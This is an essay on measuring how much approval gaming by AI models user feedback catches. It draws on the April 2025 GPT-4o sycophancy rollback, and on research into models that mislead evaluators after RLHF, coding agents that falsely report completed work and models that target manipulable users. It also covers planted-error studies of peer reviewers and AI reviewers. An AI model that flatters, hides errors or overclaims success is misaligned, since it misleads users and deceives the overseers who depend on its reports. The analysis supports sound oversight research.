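# Measuring how much approval gaming user feedback catches, with planted errors, audits and usage analysis

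## What it means to measure the coverage of user feedback

Approval gaming is behaviour by an AI model that wins a user's approval without delivering what that approval should reflect. For example, a user asks for working code, gets code that only looks as if it works, and clicks the thumbs-up. The problem is about as old as training AI systems on human judgement. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early experiment with that method, in which people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. A robot whose task was to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers were able to fix this because someone noticed it. They added thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

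Iterative deployment means releasing steadily more capable models so that developers can learn from each one in use. Its advocates expect it to expose approval gaming while the stakes are still low. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends iterative deployment in general, arguing that developers make the next system safe by learning from experience with today's.

Whether this works for approval gaming depends on how much of it user feedback catches. User feedback here means anything users do that gives a developer information about quality, including ratings, complaints, corrections typed into the chat, and public posts.

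### Five forms of approval gaming

Flattery is the best-known form of approval gaming because of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains.

A concealed error is wrong in a way that the user's own checks will miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model on programming problems and found that some of its incorrect programs passed every test that the human evaluators thought to write. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback: the model learns to produce whatever people, or a second model that imitates people's ratings, score highly.)

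*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) has a good example of a false claim of completion. A coding agent, meaning a model that edits and runs software on its own, had to put the same indexes on newly created, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But whenever a table already had a certain kind of key, the code exited before adding the indexes. Of the paper's unfaithful claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated success in some way.

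The same paper gives an example of an omitted caveat. An agent assured a user that a program "should start normally" but didn't warn that its test had never involved the real services. The user tried again at once, and the program still hung.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe cases of unwarranted confidence. They call specific answers to questions that nobody could answer "false precision". In one group of conversations, Claude drafted romantic messages for users to send and attached probability assessments to them.

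The definition leaves out intent. A model that hides a fault in its code and a model that hasn't detected the fault can produce the same text and earn the same thumbs-up. The difference matters a good deal for fixing the problem, but not for counting what users catch. The definition excludes errors that the model openly flags, because the user then knows about them when giving approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) uses the related term "feedback gaming", and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses "overclaiming". The latter also notes that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaimed success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Developers therefore already look for some of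 this with their own methods, but measuring how much of it users would have caught unaided is a separate task.

### Caught and missed

Coverage is the share of all actual cases of a problem that a detector catches (statisticians call it recall, and doctors call it sensitivity):

coverage = caught / (caught + missed)

Suppose 100 users complain in a month about false claims of completion. Coverage is 50% if the model made 200 such claims and 0.5% if it made 20,000. The complaint log is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the false claims that nobody reported.

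Tracking complaints over time doesn't solve this problem. If complaints fall to 50 the next month, the model may have improved, or its false claims may have become harder to spot. The second explanation deserves more weight than it would for an ordinary product defect, because training on approval rewards whatever keeps complaints down.

Even the "caught" figure has to be corrected for false alarms. Meta put a chatbot on a public website in 2022 and asked paid crowdworkers to review users' reactions to it. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that the crowdworkers agreed with 79% of the dislikes. The other 21% look like false alarms, though the crowdworkers may have been wrong instead.

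Coverage differs from the share of all conversations that draw a complaint. That share's denominator includes every conversation in which nothing went wrong, so a figure of 2% could mean that users caught every problem or almost none.

### From a bad answer to a developer who understands it

For user feedback to work as a detector, four things have to happen in order:

1. The user notices that something is wrong.
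2. The user reports it.
3. The report reaches someone at the developer.
4. The developer recognises the pattern behind it.

Each probability is conditional on the step before, so they multiply. With made-up but not outlandish values:

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.006, or 0.6%

No single value in that product is shocking, and still 994 cases in 1,000 get lost.

For the first step, the human study by Wen and colleagues gives a rough idea of the range. They hired evaluators, paid them more for correct verdicts, and gave them three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers knew which outputs were wrong. In one question-answering setup, evaluators approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% after it, which means that after training they noticed about 30%. For programs, approval of wrong outputs rose from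 29.6% to 47.9%. (The questions had two possible answers, so someone flipping a coin would have approved about half of the wrong ones. After RLHF the evaluators did worse than the coin.)

These figures are seriously disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training procedure cut the passages so short that some 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question, and that the reward model was never given the passage. Training under these conditions could only teach a model to sound right. When they fixed these problems in the setup with the 70.2% figure and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the gaming of the reward disappeared. They did not repeat the human study. Their result undercuts the claim that ordinary RLHF makes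 models this misleading, along with the sizes of the before-and-after jumps. It doesn't affect the finding that people given a few minutes and a fluent argument approve many wrong answers. Real users might do better than these evaluators, since they know their own business and find out later when the code fails, or worse, since nobody pays them to check.

The evidence on the second step is firmer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined the logs of 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant over nine weeks, about 36,000 turns. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. A language model that scored the tone of what they typed next found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns. If negative wording is taken as a crude sign of a noticed fault, fewer than one noticed fault in ten would have produced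 a rating, even if every click had been a thumbs-down on one of those turns. A reasonable guess for the share of noticed faults that users rate is therefore 0.05.

Other channels contain far more feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in the chat text of 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one public dataset, and 454 of the first 1,000 in another. A "reporting rate" therefore means little unless we know which channel it counts.

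But no one at the developer sees a correction typed into a chat until somebody searches the logs for it, which is the third step. A rating can also be used in training without anyone reading the conversation it came from, as some thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was before the GPT-4o update.

Failures at the fourth step are harder to notice. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check outputs are human evaluators too, so the same outputs can fool them. Ratings may also mislead developers. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average approval to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs or decisions, so a developer who relies on average ratings would count those conversations as successes.

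Multiplying average probabilities gives the right coverage only if the bad cases fall on average users. Williams and Carroll trained models on feedback from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were vulnerable to manipulation, and the models learned to target that 2% and behave well with everybody else. Suppose the vulnerable users notice 1% of manipulation and the rest would notice 30%. The average across all users is about 29%, but every case of manipulation involves a user with only a 1% chance of noticing it. Using the average would overstate coverage by a factor of nearly thirty.

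### Catching the instance and discovering the type

"Do users catch it?" can be a question about instance coverage or type discovery. Instance coverage is the share of individual bad conversations that users flag. In the example above it is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%, before accounting for any lost reports. Type discovery is whether the developer learns of a kind of bad behaviour at all, however few instances users flag.

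The first can be tiny while the second is close to certain, because volume makes up for it. If each case independently has probability *p* of getting through all four steps, the chance that at least one of *N* cases gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 0.6%, the developer has a 45% chance of learning that the behaviour exists after a hundred cases, and a 99.8% chance after a thousand. A popular chatbot can produce a thousand cases of a common fault very quickly. This is the sound part of the argument for iterative deployment, and it holds even though most users never complain.

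This calculation is weakest in its assumption that cases are caught independently. If an error is invisible to every user who meets it, *p* is zero and so is the result, at any volume. If the developer has no category for the behaviour, a thousand reports can fail together at the fourth step. Deployment should therefore expose flattery, which any user can see on the screen, much more reliably than concealed errors. Even when *p* is above zero, the delay can be long. At *p* = 0.6%, the developer waits through about 167 cases on average before the first one gets through, which is tolerable for a fawning compliment but much less so for a fault that does lasting damage each time. Discovering a type of behaviour also doesn't show how common it is or whether a fix has worked, because measuring either requires the denominator.

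### Three ways to obtain the missing denominator

The most direct way to measure coverage is to plant a known number of errors and count how many of them people report. If a researcher inserts 40 errors and readers flag 10, coverage of those errors is 25%, with no estimate needed. (Software engineers also use such counts to estimate how many unplanted errors remain.) There is always doubt about whether planted errors resemble natural ones. Wen and colleagues encountered a similar problem with an error detector, a classifier applied to a model's internal activations. An earlier team had used the technique to identify a deliberately sabotaged model's flawed programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the errors of Wen's own model. Human readers could show the same gap, and planted errors that are too easy to spot will make any detector look better than it is.

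A developer can also audit a random sample by having reviewers examine conversations whether or not anyone complained. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) did this on a small scale with conversations from 2022. Users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs-up to 2.6%. Crowdworkers then judged 6,207 messages that had drawn no reaction, with three workers judging each message, and rated 82.5% of them good. Per thousand messages, users therefore gave 22 thumbs-downs and left roughly 167 bad messages without a reaction, so coverage was about 12%, or 9% if a fifth of the thumbs-downs were false alarms. (This ignores bad messages that users liked.) Most of the complaints were about nonsensical or off-topic replies, which aren't attempts to please the user, so coverage of approval gaming would presumably be lower. However, a random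 audit finds few examples of rare behaviour. Sharma and colleagues estimated that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, and a random sample of 6,207 conversations would contain about five of those.

Machine classification of all traffic, or a very large share of it, can find enough cases to study even when they are rare. Sharma and colleagues had language models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations with a privacy-preserving method that shows staff totals and summaries but not individual chats. Classifiers also miss cases. The study's first-pass filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations and dropped the rest before the main classification. When true cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If a million conversations include 760 true cases, a classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others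 adds about 1,000 false cases, so more than half of its flags are wrong even if it catches all 760. Classification is also limited to what appears in the transcript. If a user acts on bad advice, regrets it and never comes back, the transcript doesn't record the harm, which is why Sharma and colleagues treat their count of harm that actually occurred as a likely lower bound.

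## What users caught and missed in the April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025, users caught approval gaming in a GPT-4o update within days, and OpenAI reversed the update. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI changed its personality every few months. The new version was rolled out on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May, staff monitored usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

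Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version back overnight and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

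### How thumbs-up clicks became a reward

When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it scores each response with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. This signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

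A signal can lose its influence without anyone altering it. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the total reward is a weighted average and *w* is the weight on thumbs, then

honest answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.6 + 0.2*w*

The honest answer gets the higher combined score when *w* is below 0.4. Above 0.4, the flattering answer does, so training favors it even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher. These numbers are made up; OpenAI hasn't published its weights or how it combines signals.

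OpenAI's accounts leave it unclear whether thumbs data was new to training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation from earlier the same week, says the company already used thumbs data to teach its models. The fuller account calls the signal "additional" and says the update introduced it. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the fuller account to mean that thumbs data was new to training. OpenAI said only that the changes "may have played a part" in the sycophancy, and it didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal.

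### What each detector found

| Detector | What it examined | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to prepared test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Positive |
| Expert testers | Their own conversations with the model before launch | Something "felt" slightly off |
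| Public complaints | Whatever users chose to post after launch | Strongly negative |

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the offline evaluations included no deployment test for it. Good results on those evaluations were therefore little evidence that the update wasn't sycophantic.

An A/B test gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people who still have the old one. OpenAI tested several candidates this way, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

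Accounts of the expert testers conflict. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and a member of that team said HH had felt off. Perhaps a Slack discussion didn't count as a formal flag. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had recognised the problem before the public complained, and the complaints added enough pressure for OpenAI to overrule the metrics.

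CNN (2025) described users sharing screenshots and anecdotes of over-the-top praise. Some of the examples were funny, such as the chatbot saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports more serious examples, in which the chatbot reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

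### Why ratings and complaints disagreed

User feedback favored the update in A/B tests but opposed it in public complaints, probably partly because people were judging different things. A thumbs-up or a side-by-side choice rates one response, and one warm response can be pleasant. The warmth becomes tiresome, or alarming, when ChatGPT calls ten questions in a row brilliant. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

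A/B tests average users' ratings, while public complaints get noticed when there are many of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 disliked the new version enough to post about it, there would be 50,000 posts. In an A/B test with 100,000 participants, the same rate would produce ten, which nobody would notice. The average rating could be equally favourable in both cases, so the outcry doesn't show that most users disliked the update.

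In the coverage formula, a missed case leaves no report, but a user who enjoys being flattered may click thumbs-up on a bad response. The log then contains a favourable report about that response, and if the developer trains on the clicks, the training rewards the model for flattering users.

### What deployment can take credit for

This episode is good evidence for iterative deployment. The update had passed the offline evaluations and done well in the A/B test, and OpenAI had knowingly launched it despite testers' unease. After two days of full release, the company recognised its mistake. Within five days of starting the rollout, it had withdrawn the model from free users and was withdrawing it from the rest. A company without outside users would have had only some experts' vague discomfort to weigh against good scores, and might well have kept the model. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, arguing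 that real-world use helps it spot subtle or emerging problems, such as changes in tone, that its evaluations miss.

The flattery was unusually easy to catch because it was plainly visible and came suddenly, so users could compare it with the version they had used just before the update. When sycophancy grows a little with each update, users have no such contrast, because the previous version is also slightly more sycophantic than the one before it.

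Removing the conspicuous cases may also leave the subtle ones in place. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that training against sycophancy might only teach a model to avoid it where it would be obvious. Mowshowitz shares this worry in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, although he thinks moving from blatant to subtle sycophancy is a large improvement in the short term.

The history of the previous version gives this reply some support. The rollback restored a model from late March, known internally as GG, as the default, with an adjusted system prompt. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI chose GG because going back to an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A new default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August.

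The same investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters don't tie each case to a version of the model, and their count doesn't show how common such crises were. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

Some of the early warnings came from satisfied users. In March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and OpenAI's strategy chief later said that this was how the company became aware of the behaviour. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Connor Leahy as saying that after the April update he received at least ten times as many unsolicited "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" a day as usual. This is one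 person's anecdote, but the senders presumably weren't complaining to OpenAI about the model that had encouraged them.

However, OpenAI knew by the end of April that GG was sycophantic and kept it anyway, so GG is not a clean example of failed detection. The difference between GG and HH seems to be how OpenAI acted on what it knew. It withdrew HH, which had caused an uproar, and kept the milder GG for its other merits.

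Some users also complained in August, when the less validating GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. They said that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them, and the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A complaint count would have shown a problem both in April, when the model flattered too much, and in August, when it flattered less.

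### The numbers that would settle it

OpenAI has not published a count of the conversations that the April update affected. The figure of 500 million weekly users is an upper limit on how many people could have used the new version in a week, but it doesn't show how many received sycophantic answers, how many of those noticed, or how many complained. The episode is therefore evidence about type discovery but not about instance coverage, which could have been 10% or 0.01%.

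A random sample of conversations from those days, with reviewers marking the sycophantic ones, would supply the denominator. Matching the sample to ratings and complaints typed into the chat would then give instance coverage for those channels. (Posts on social media are harder to match to a conversation.)

It would also help to know how thumbs ratings moved over that weekend. OpenAI says it monitored user feedback but doesn't say which kind revealed the problem. If ratings stayed high while complaints increased, the ratings failed to detect this fault and OpenAI was relying on people who posted in public. If ratings fell, a larger or longer A/B test might have caught the problem before launch.

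To settle the dispute over gradual change, OpenAI could score samples from each update since 2024 for sycophancy and compare the scores with users' complaints at the time. Slow drift would eventually show up in complaints if they tracked the level of sycophancy, but not if they tracked only the size of the latest increase.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and poor reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, plan an opt-in trial phase for some releases and explain known limitations in its release notes. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to collect feedback in a way that favours long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI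 did not commit to stopping its use of thumbs data as a reward. The omission matters because that reward encourages every form of approval gaming, and a sycophancy test catches only the form its designers had in mind.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the clearest evidence of follow-through. On a fixed set of prompts that could elicit sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. A version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users.

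This kind of measurement, which was missing in April, doesn't depend on anyone complaining. But OpenAI published only the relative change. A 69% fall could mean that sycophantic responses went from 10% of the total to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the evaluations used the same score or a similar one, and the model had learned forms of flattery that the score doesn't detect, the 69% figure would overstate the improvement.

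Later system cards report less about sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a test of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) report emotional-reliance results but no sycophancy score among their safety evaluations. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally. Emotional-reliance tests are a poor substitute for sycophancy tests, since a model can praise a bad business plan without making anyone dependent on it. Audits of real traffic have continued for other problems. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* estimates rates of disallowed content on de-identified conversations.

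The two 2026 cards also report a test for factual errors made up of conversations that users had flagged as containing them. On these prompts, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. Testing on flagged conversations is a sensible use of feedback, but errors that no user noticed can't enter the test set this way. OpenAI also warns that the set doesn't represent ordinary traffic.

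Outside research also suggests improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, says that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. But in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, some users say the flattery is as bad as ever, and others suspect it has only become harder to detect. The writer's five tests suggested that it had decreased, but the prompts were written to provoke obvious flattery and would probably miss the subtler kind.

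## Errors planted in research papers to test peer reviewers and readers

Like OpenAI in April 2025, journal editors see only the faults that people report. In peer review, outside experts read a manuscript and advise the editor on whether to publish it, but nobody can tell from their reviews how much they overlooked. To measure this, some medical researchers and editors in the 1990s began adding errors to manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers mentioned.

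### The BMJ trial

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, report a large experiment testing whether training improves reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. They took three published papers, each about a randomised trial (one that assigns participants to treatments by chance), removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers judged the first paper before any training. One group then attended a one-day workshop, a second group received a package to study at home, and a third group got no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third paper about six months after that.

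In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper. Reviewers found 30% in the second paper and 33% in the third. Dropout may explain part of this slight rise, since reviewers who left the study after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

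Training reviewers helped a little, but the benefit did not last. On the second paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Of the workshop participants who gave an opinion, 81% had expected their reviews to improve. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of peer reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

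Some errors were much easier to find than others. In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned its participants. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were worse at catching errors about the study's context.

The reviewers also differed in how many errors they reported. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first paper. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each of the nine errors, independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been about √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71) = 1.4. It would have been lower still if some errors were harder to find than others and the average chance stayed the same. So some reviewers must have been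 a good deal more thorough than others, or at least have written more down.

### Missed, or just not mentioned

Reviewers may notice more errors than they report, and the data don't show how many they left out. Times Higher Education published a letter from a scientist who had reviewed a manuscript for the BMJ without knowing that it contained eight planted errors. He listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting a paper.

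Reviewers who didn't reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did, so stopping early after deciding to reject can't explain all the missed errors. On the second paper, 24% of the untrained reviewers didn't recommend rejection, although the paper had nine major faults. Still, 29% is best read as the share of errors that reviewers both noticed and thought worth reporting. Similarly, a user who notices a mistake in a chatbot's answer and fixes it without reporting it would be counted as having missed it.

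Another doubt is that Schroter's reviewers knew about the test, so they may not have behaved normally. In 1998, Godlee and two colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, some of whom believed it was an ordinary submission. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average, and those who believed this didn't differ significantly from the rest. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to the number found.

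Reviewers found fewer planted errors when a paper reported a positive result. Science News' *Journal bias* describes an experiment by a team led by Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon. The team wrote two versions of an invented trial report with the same five planted errors. The treatment made a difference in one version but not in the other. Reviewers at two orthopaedics journals were randomly assigned one of the versions, and 210 returned reviews. On average, they found 0.85 errors (17%) in the version with no effect and 0.41 (8%) in the positive one. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although it was word for word the same in both.

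Because the assignment was random, the good result itself must have lowered detection. This is a problem for anyone who relies on users to catch approval gaming. A coding agent that falsely reports success also presents its errors alongside a welcome result, and the user has more reason than a journal reviewer to want that result to be true. However, nobody in this experiment was using an AI model, so the size of the effect may be different for people who are.

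### 260 readers and one trial report

In another experiment from 1998, Baxt and colleagues used a wholly fictitious manuscript, and their reviewers also had difficulty finding the errors. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* by using a published article that was already full of errors. The article reported on a stem cell treatment for chronic heart failure, with 191 treated patients and 200 controls.

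The team counted discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true. For example, the article gave a proportion of the 200 controls as 18.1%, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5%. It gave the change from 1,546 to 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7. Some patients came back for examinations after the survival analysis had recorded them as dead or lost to follow-up.

Cole and colleagues had found 37 discrepancies in a prolonged analysis. They recruited 260 readers, half of them medical students and the rest ranging from junior doctors to professors, and asked them to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. Those who noted their time typically spent about 20 minutes. The readers found two discrepancies that the team had missed, which brought the total to 39. There may be more that nobody has found, so the total used to calculate a catch rate for natural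 errors is always a minimum. Researchers who plant errors know exactly how many they planted.

Each of the 260 readers could have found 39 discrepancies, for a total of 10,140 possible detections. They made 474, or 4.7%, and 161 readers (62%) found none. Readers most often noticed a difference between the groups' ejection fractions (a measure of how well the heart pumps) before treatment began, but 82% missed even that. No reader noticed that the article implied a patient had a New York Heart Association class of −24.8, on a scale of heart failure symptoms that runs from 1 to 4.

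The 4.7% could overstate or understate how much other readers would catch. The scoring was generous, because anyone who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for all discrepancies of that type in the table. The team had also told readers what to look for, which authors and chatbots rarely do. But only 30% of the readers said afterwards that they had really searched both main tables for discrepancies. Many had been evaluating the results instead. Readers who had published research and who spent at least the typical time on the task found 11.5%.

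The BMJ used regular reviewers and flaws in method, while Cole and colleagues used many students and mostly numerical contradictions. Either difference could produce much of the gap between 29% at the BMJ and 4.7% here, so the gap does not measure the difference between planted and natural errors.

### Why 260 readers can all miss the same error

A 4.7% chance per reader sounds hopeless, but with enough readers it should be plenty. If one reader finds an error with probability *p*, that reader misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* readers work independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

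1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This is the formula for type discovery again, with readers of the same error in place of separate cases of a behaviour. With the average from Cole's experiment it gives

1 − (1 − 0.047)^260 = 0.999996

so all 260 readers should miss a given discrepancy about four times in a million. Even with 39 discrepancies, the chance that any of them escapes everyone is only about 1 in 7,000. Yet one did.

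The calculation fails because it gives every discrepancy the average *p*, when the real values ran from 18% down to something near zero. Suppose ten of the 39 had an 18% chance each and the other 29 had a 0.1% chance. (These values are invented.) The average is still 4.7%:

(10 × 0.18 + 29 × 0.001) / 39 = 0.047

The 260 readers would almost certainly find the ten easy errors. Each hard error would have a 23% chance of being found, so readers would find about seven and miss 22. If we had applied the average to every error, we'd have expected them to miss none. Nearly all of the individual finds are of easy errors, and finding the same error again adds nothing to what the readers know collectively.

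| Chance that one reader finds the error | Chance that at least one of 260 does | Readers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (the easiest discrepancy) | practically 100% | 16 |
| 4.7% (the average) | 99.9996% | 63 |
| 1% | 93% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 23% | about 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | about 300,000 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

The impossible heart failure score doesn't necessarily belong in the bottom row. If 1% of readers would notice an error, there is still a 7% chance that 260 readers would all miss it. The result therefore makes a *p* much above 1% unlikely, but it can't distinguish 0.1% from zero. Cole and colleagues suggest that some discrepancies may take hundreds or thousands of readers to find.

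For a given average chance of finding an error, differences between readers make it more likely that someone will find it. If 100 readers each have a 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If one reader is certain to find the error and the other 99 have no chance, the average is still 1%, but discovery is certain. In general, for a given average, independent readers are most likely to all miss an error when they are equally likely to find it. Cole's readers were very unequal. The best reader got credit for 26 discrepancies, while 62% of readers found none. If they had all had the same 4.7% chance of finding each discrepancy, only about 15% would have found none. The scoring rule will have exaggerated this inequality somewhat.

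### From one article to millions of conversations

Cole's 260 readers were all given the same article, but usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer. For instance coverage, *n* is therefore 1, however many users the chatbot has. Users of a popular chatbot catch no larger a share of its individual bad answers than similar users of an unpopular one. A large user base helps only with type discovery, and only where the same fault recurs in many conversations.

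Having many users can greatly help a developer learn about a fault. If a fault reaches 50,000 of ChatGPT's users each week, and each of them has a 0.001% chance of noticing it and getting a report through to someone who understands it, OpenAI has a 95% chance of learning about it within six weeks. Developers can also pool what people find more easily than a journal's readers can, because they have the logs in one place, although they still have to look at them. The journal that published the heart failure study knew about the discrepancies but did not pass them all on to its readers, and a later meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) included the study without any sign of having noticed them.

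But the advantage of having some readers with more expertise may disappear in a chat. A cardiologist reading the heart failure article could catch errors on behalf of everyone else, but chatbot users see only the answers to their own questions, and people who ask for basic medical advice mostly aren't cardiologists. The problem is worse if the model targets vulnerable users, as Williams and Carroll's models did, because the users best able to notice it then never see it.

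Fixing errors also changes which ones remain. In the invented example, suppose the publisher corrects all 17 or so discrepancies that readers find. The remaining 22 each have a 0.1% chance of detection, so average coverage falls from 4.7% to 0.1% even though the readers are as good as before. Similarly, the problems that users have already exposed in a model, such as the April 2025 sycophancy, are a sample of the easy ones to detect. A developer can learn little from their detection rate about the problems still in the model, which training on approval may have made even harder to detect.

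### Missing text and AI reviewers

Omissions are among the errors most likely to have a *p* near zero, because readers have to know what should have been there to notice that it is missing. An inserted mistake usually conflicts with something else on the page, which gives readers a way to notice it.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested how many planted errors AI systems catch. He drew up 62 categories of error in experimental psychology, planted 100 errors in ten open-access papers, ten in each, and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. A language model then judged whether any of a system's comments matched each planted error. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

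The seven planted errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and the assurance that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about this.

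As with Cole's readers, pooling caught fewer errors than it would have if misses were independent. Multiplying the miss rates of the 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard gives an expected 0.015 errors missed by all of them, but all 11 missed the same seven. Running the same general-purpose model three times didn't find additional errors, whereas adding different models did.

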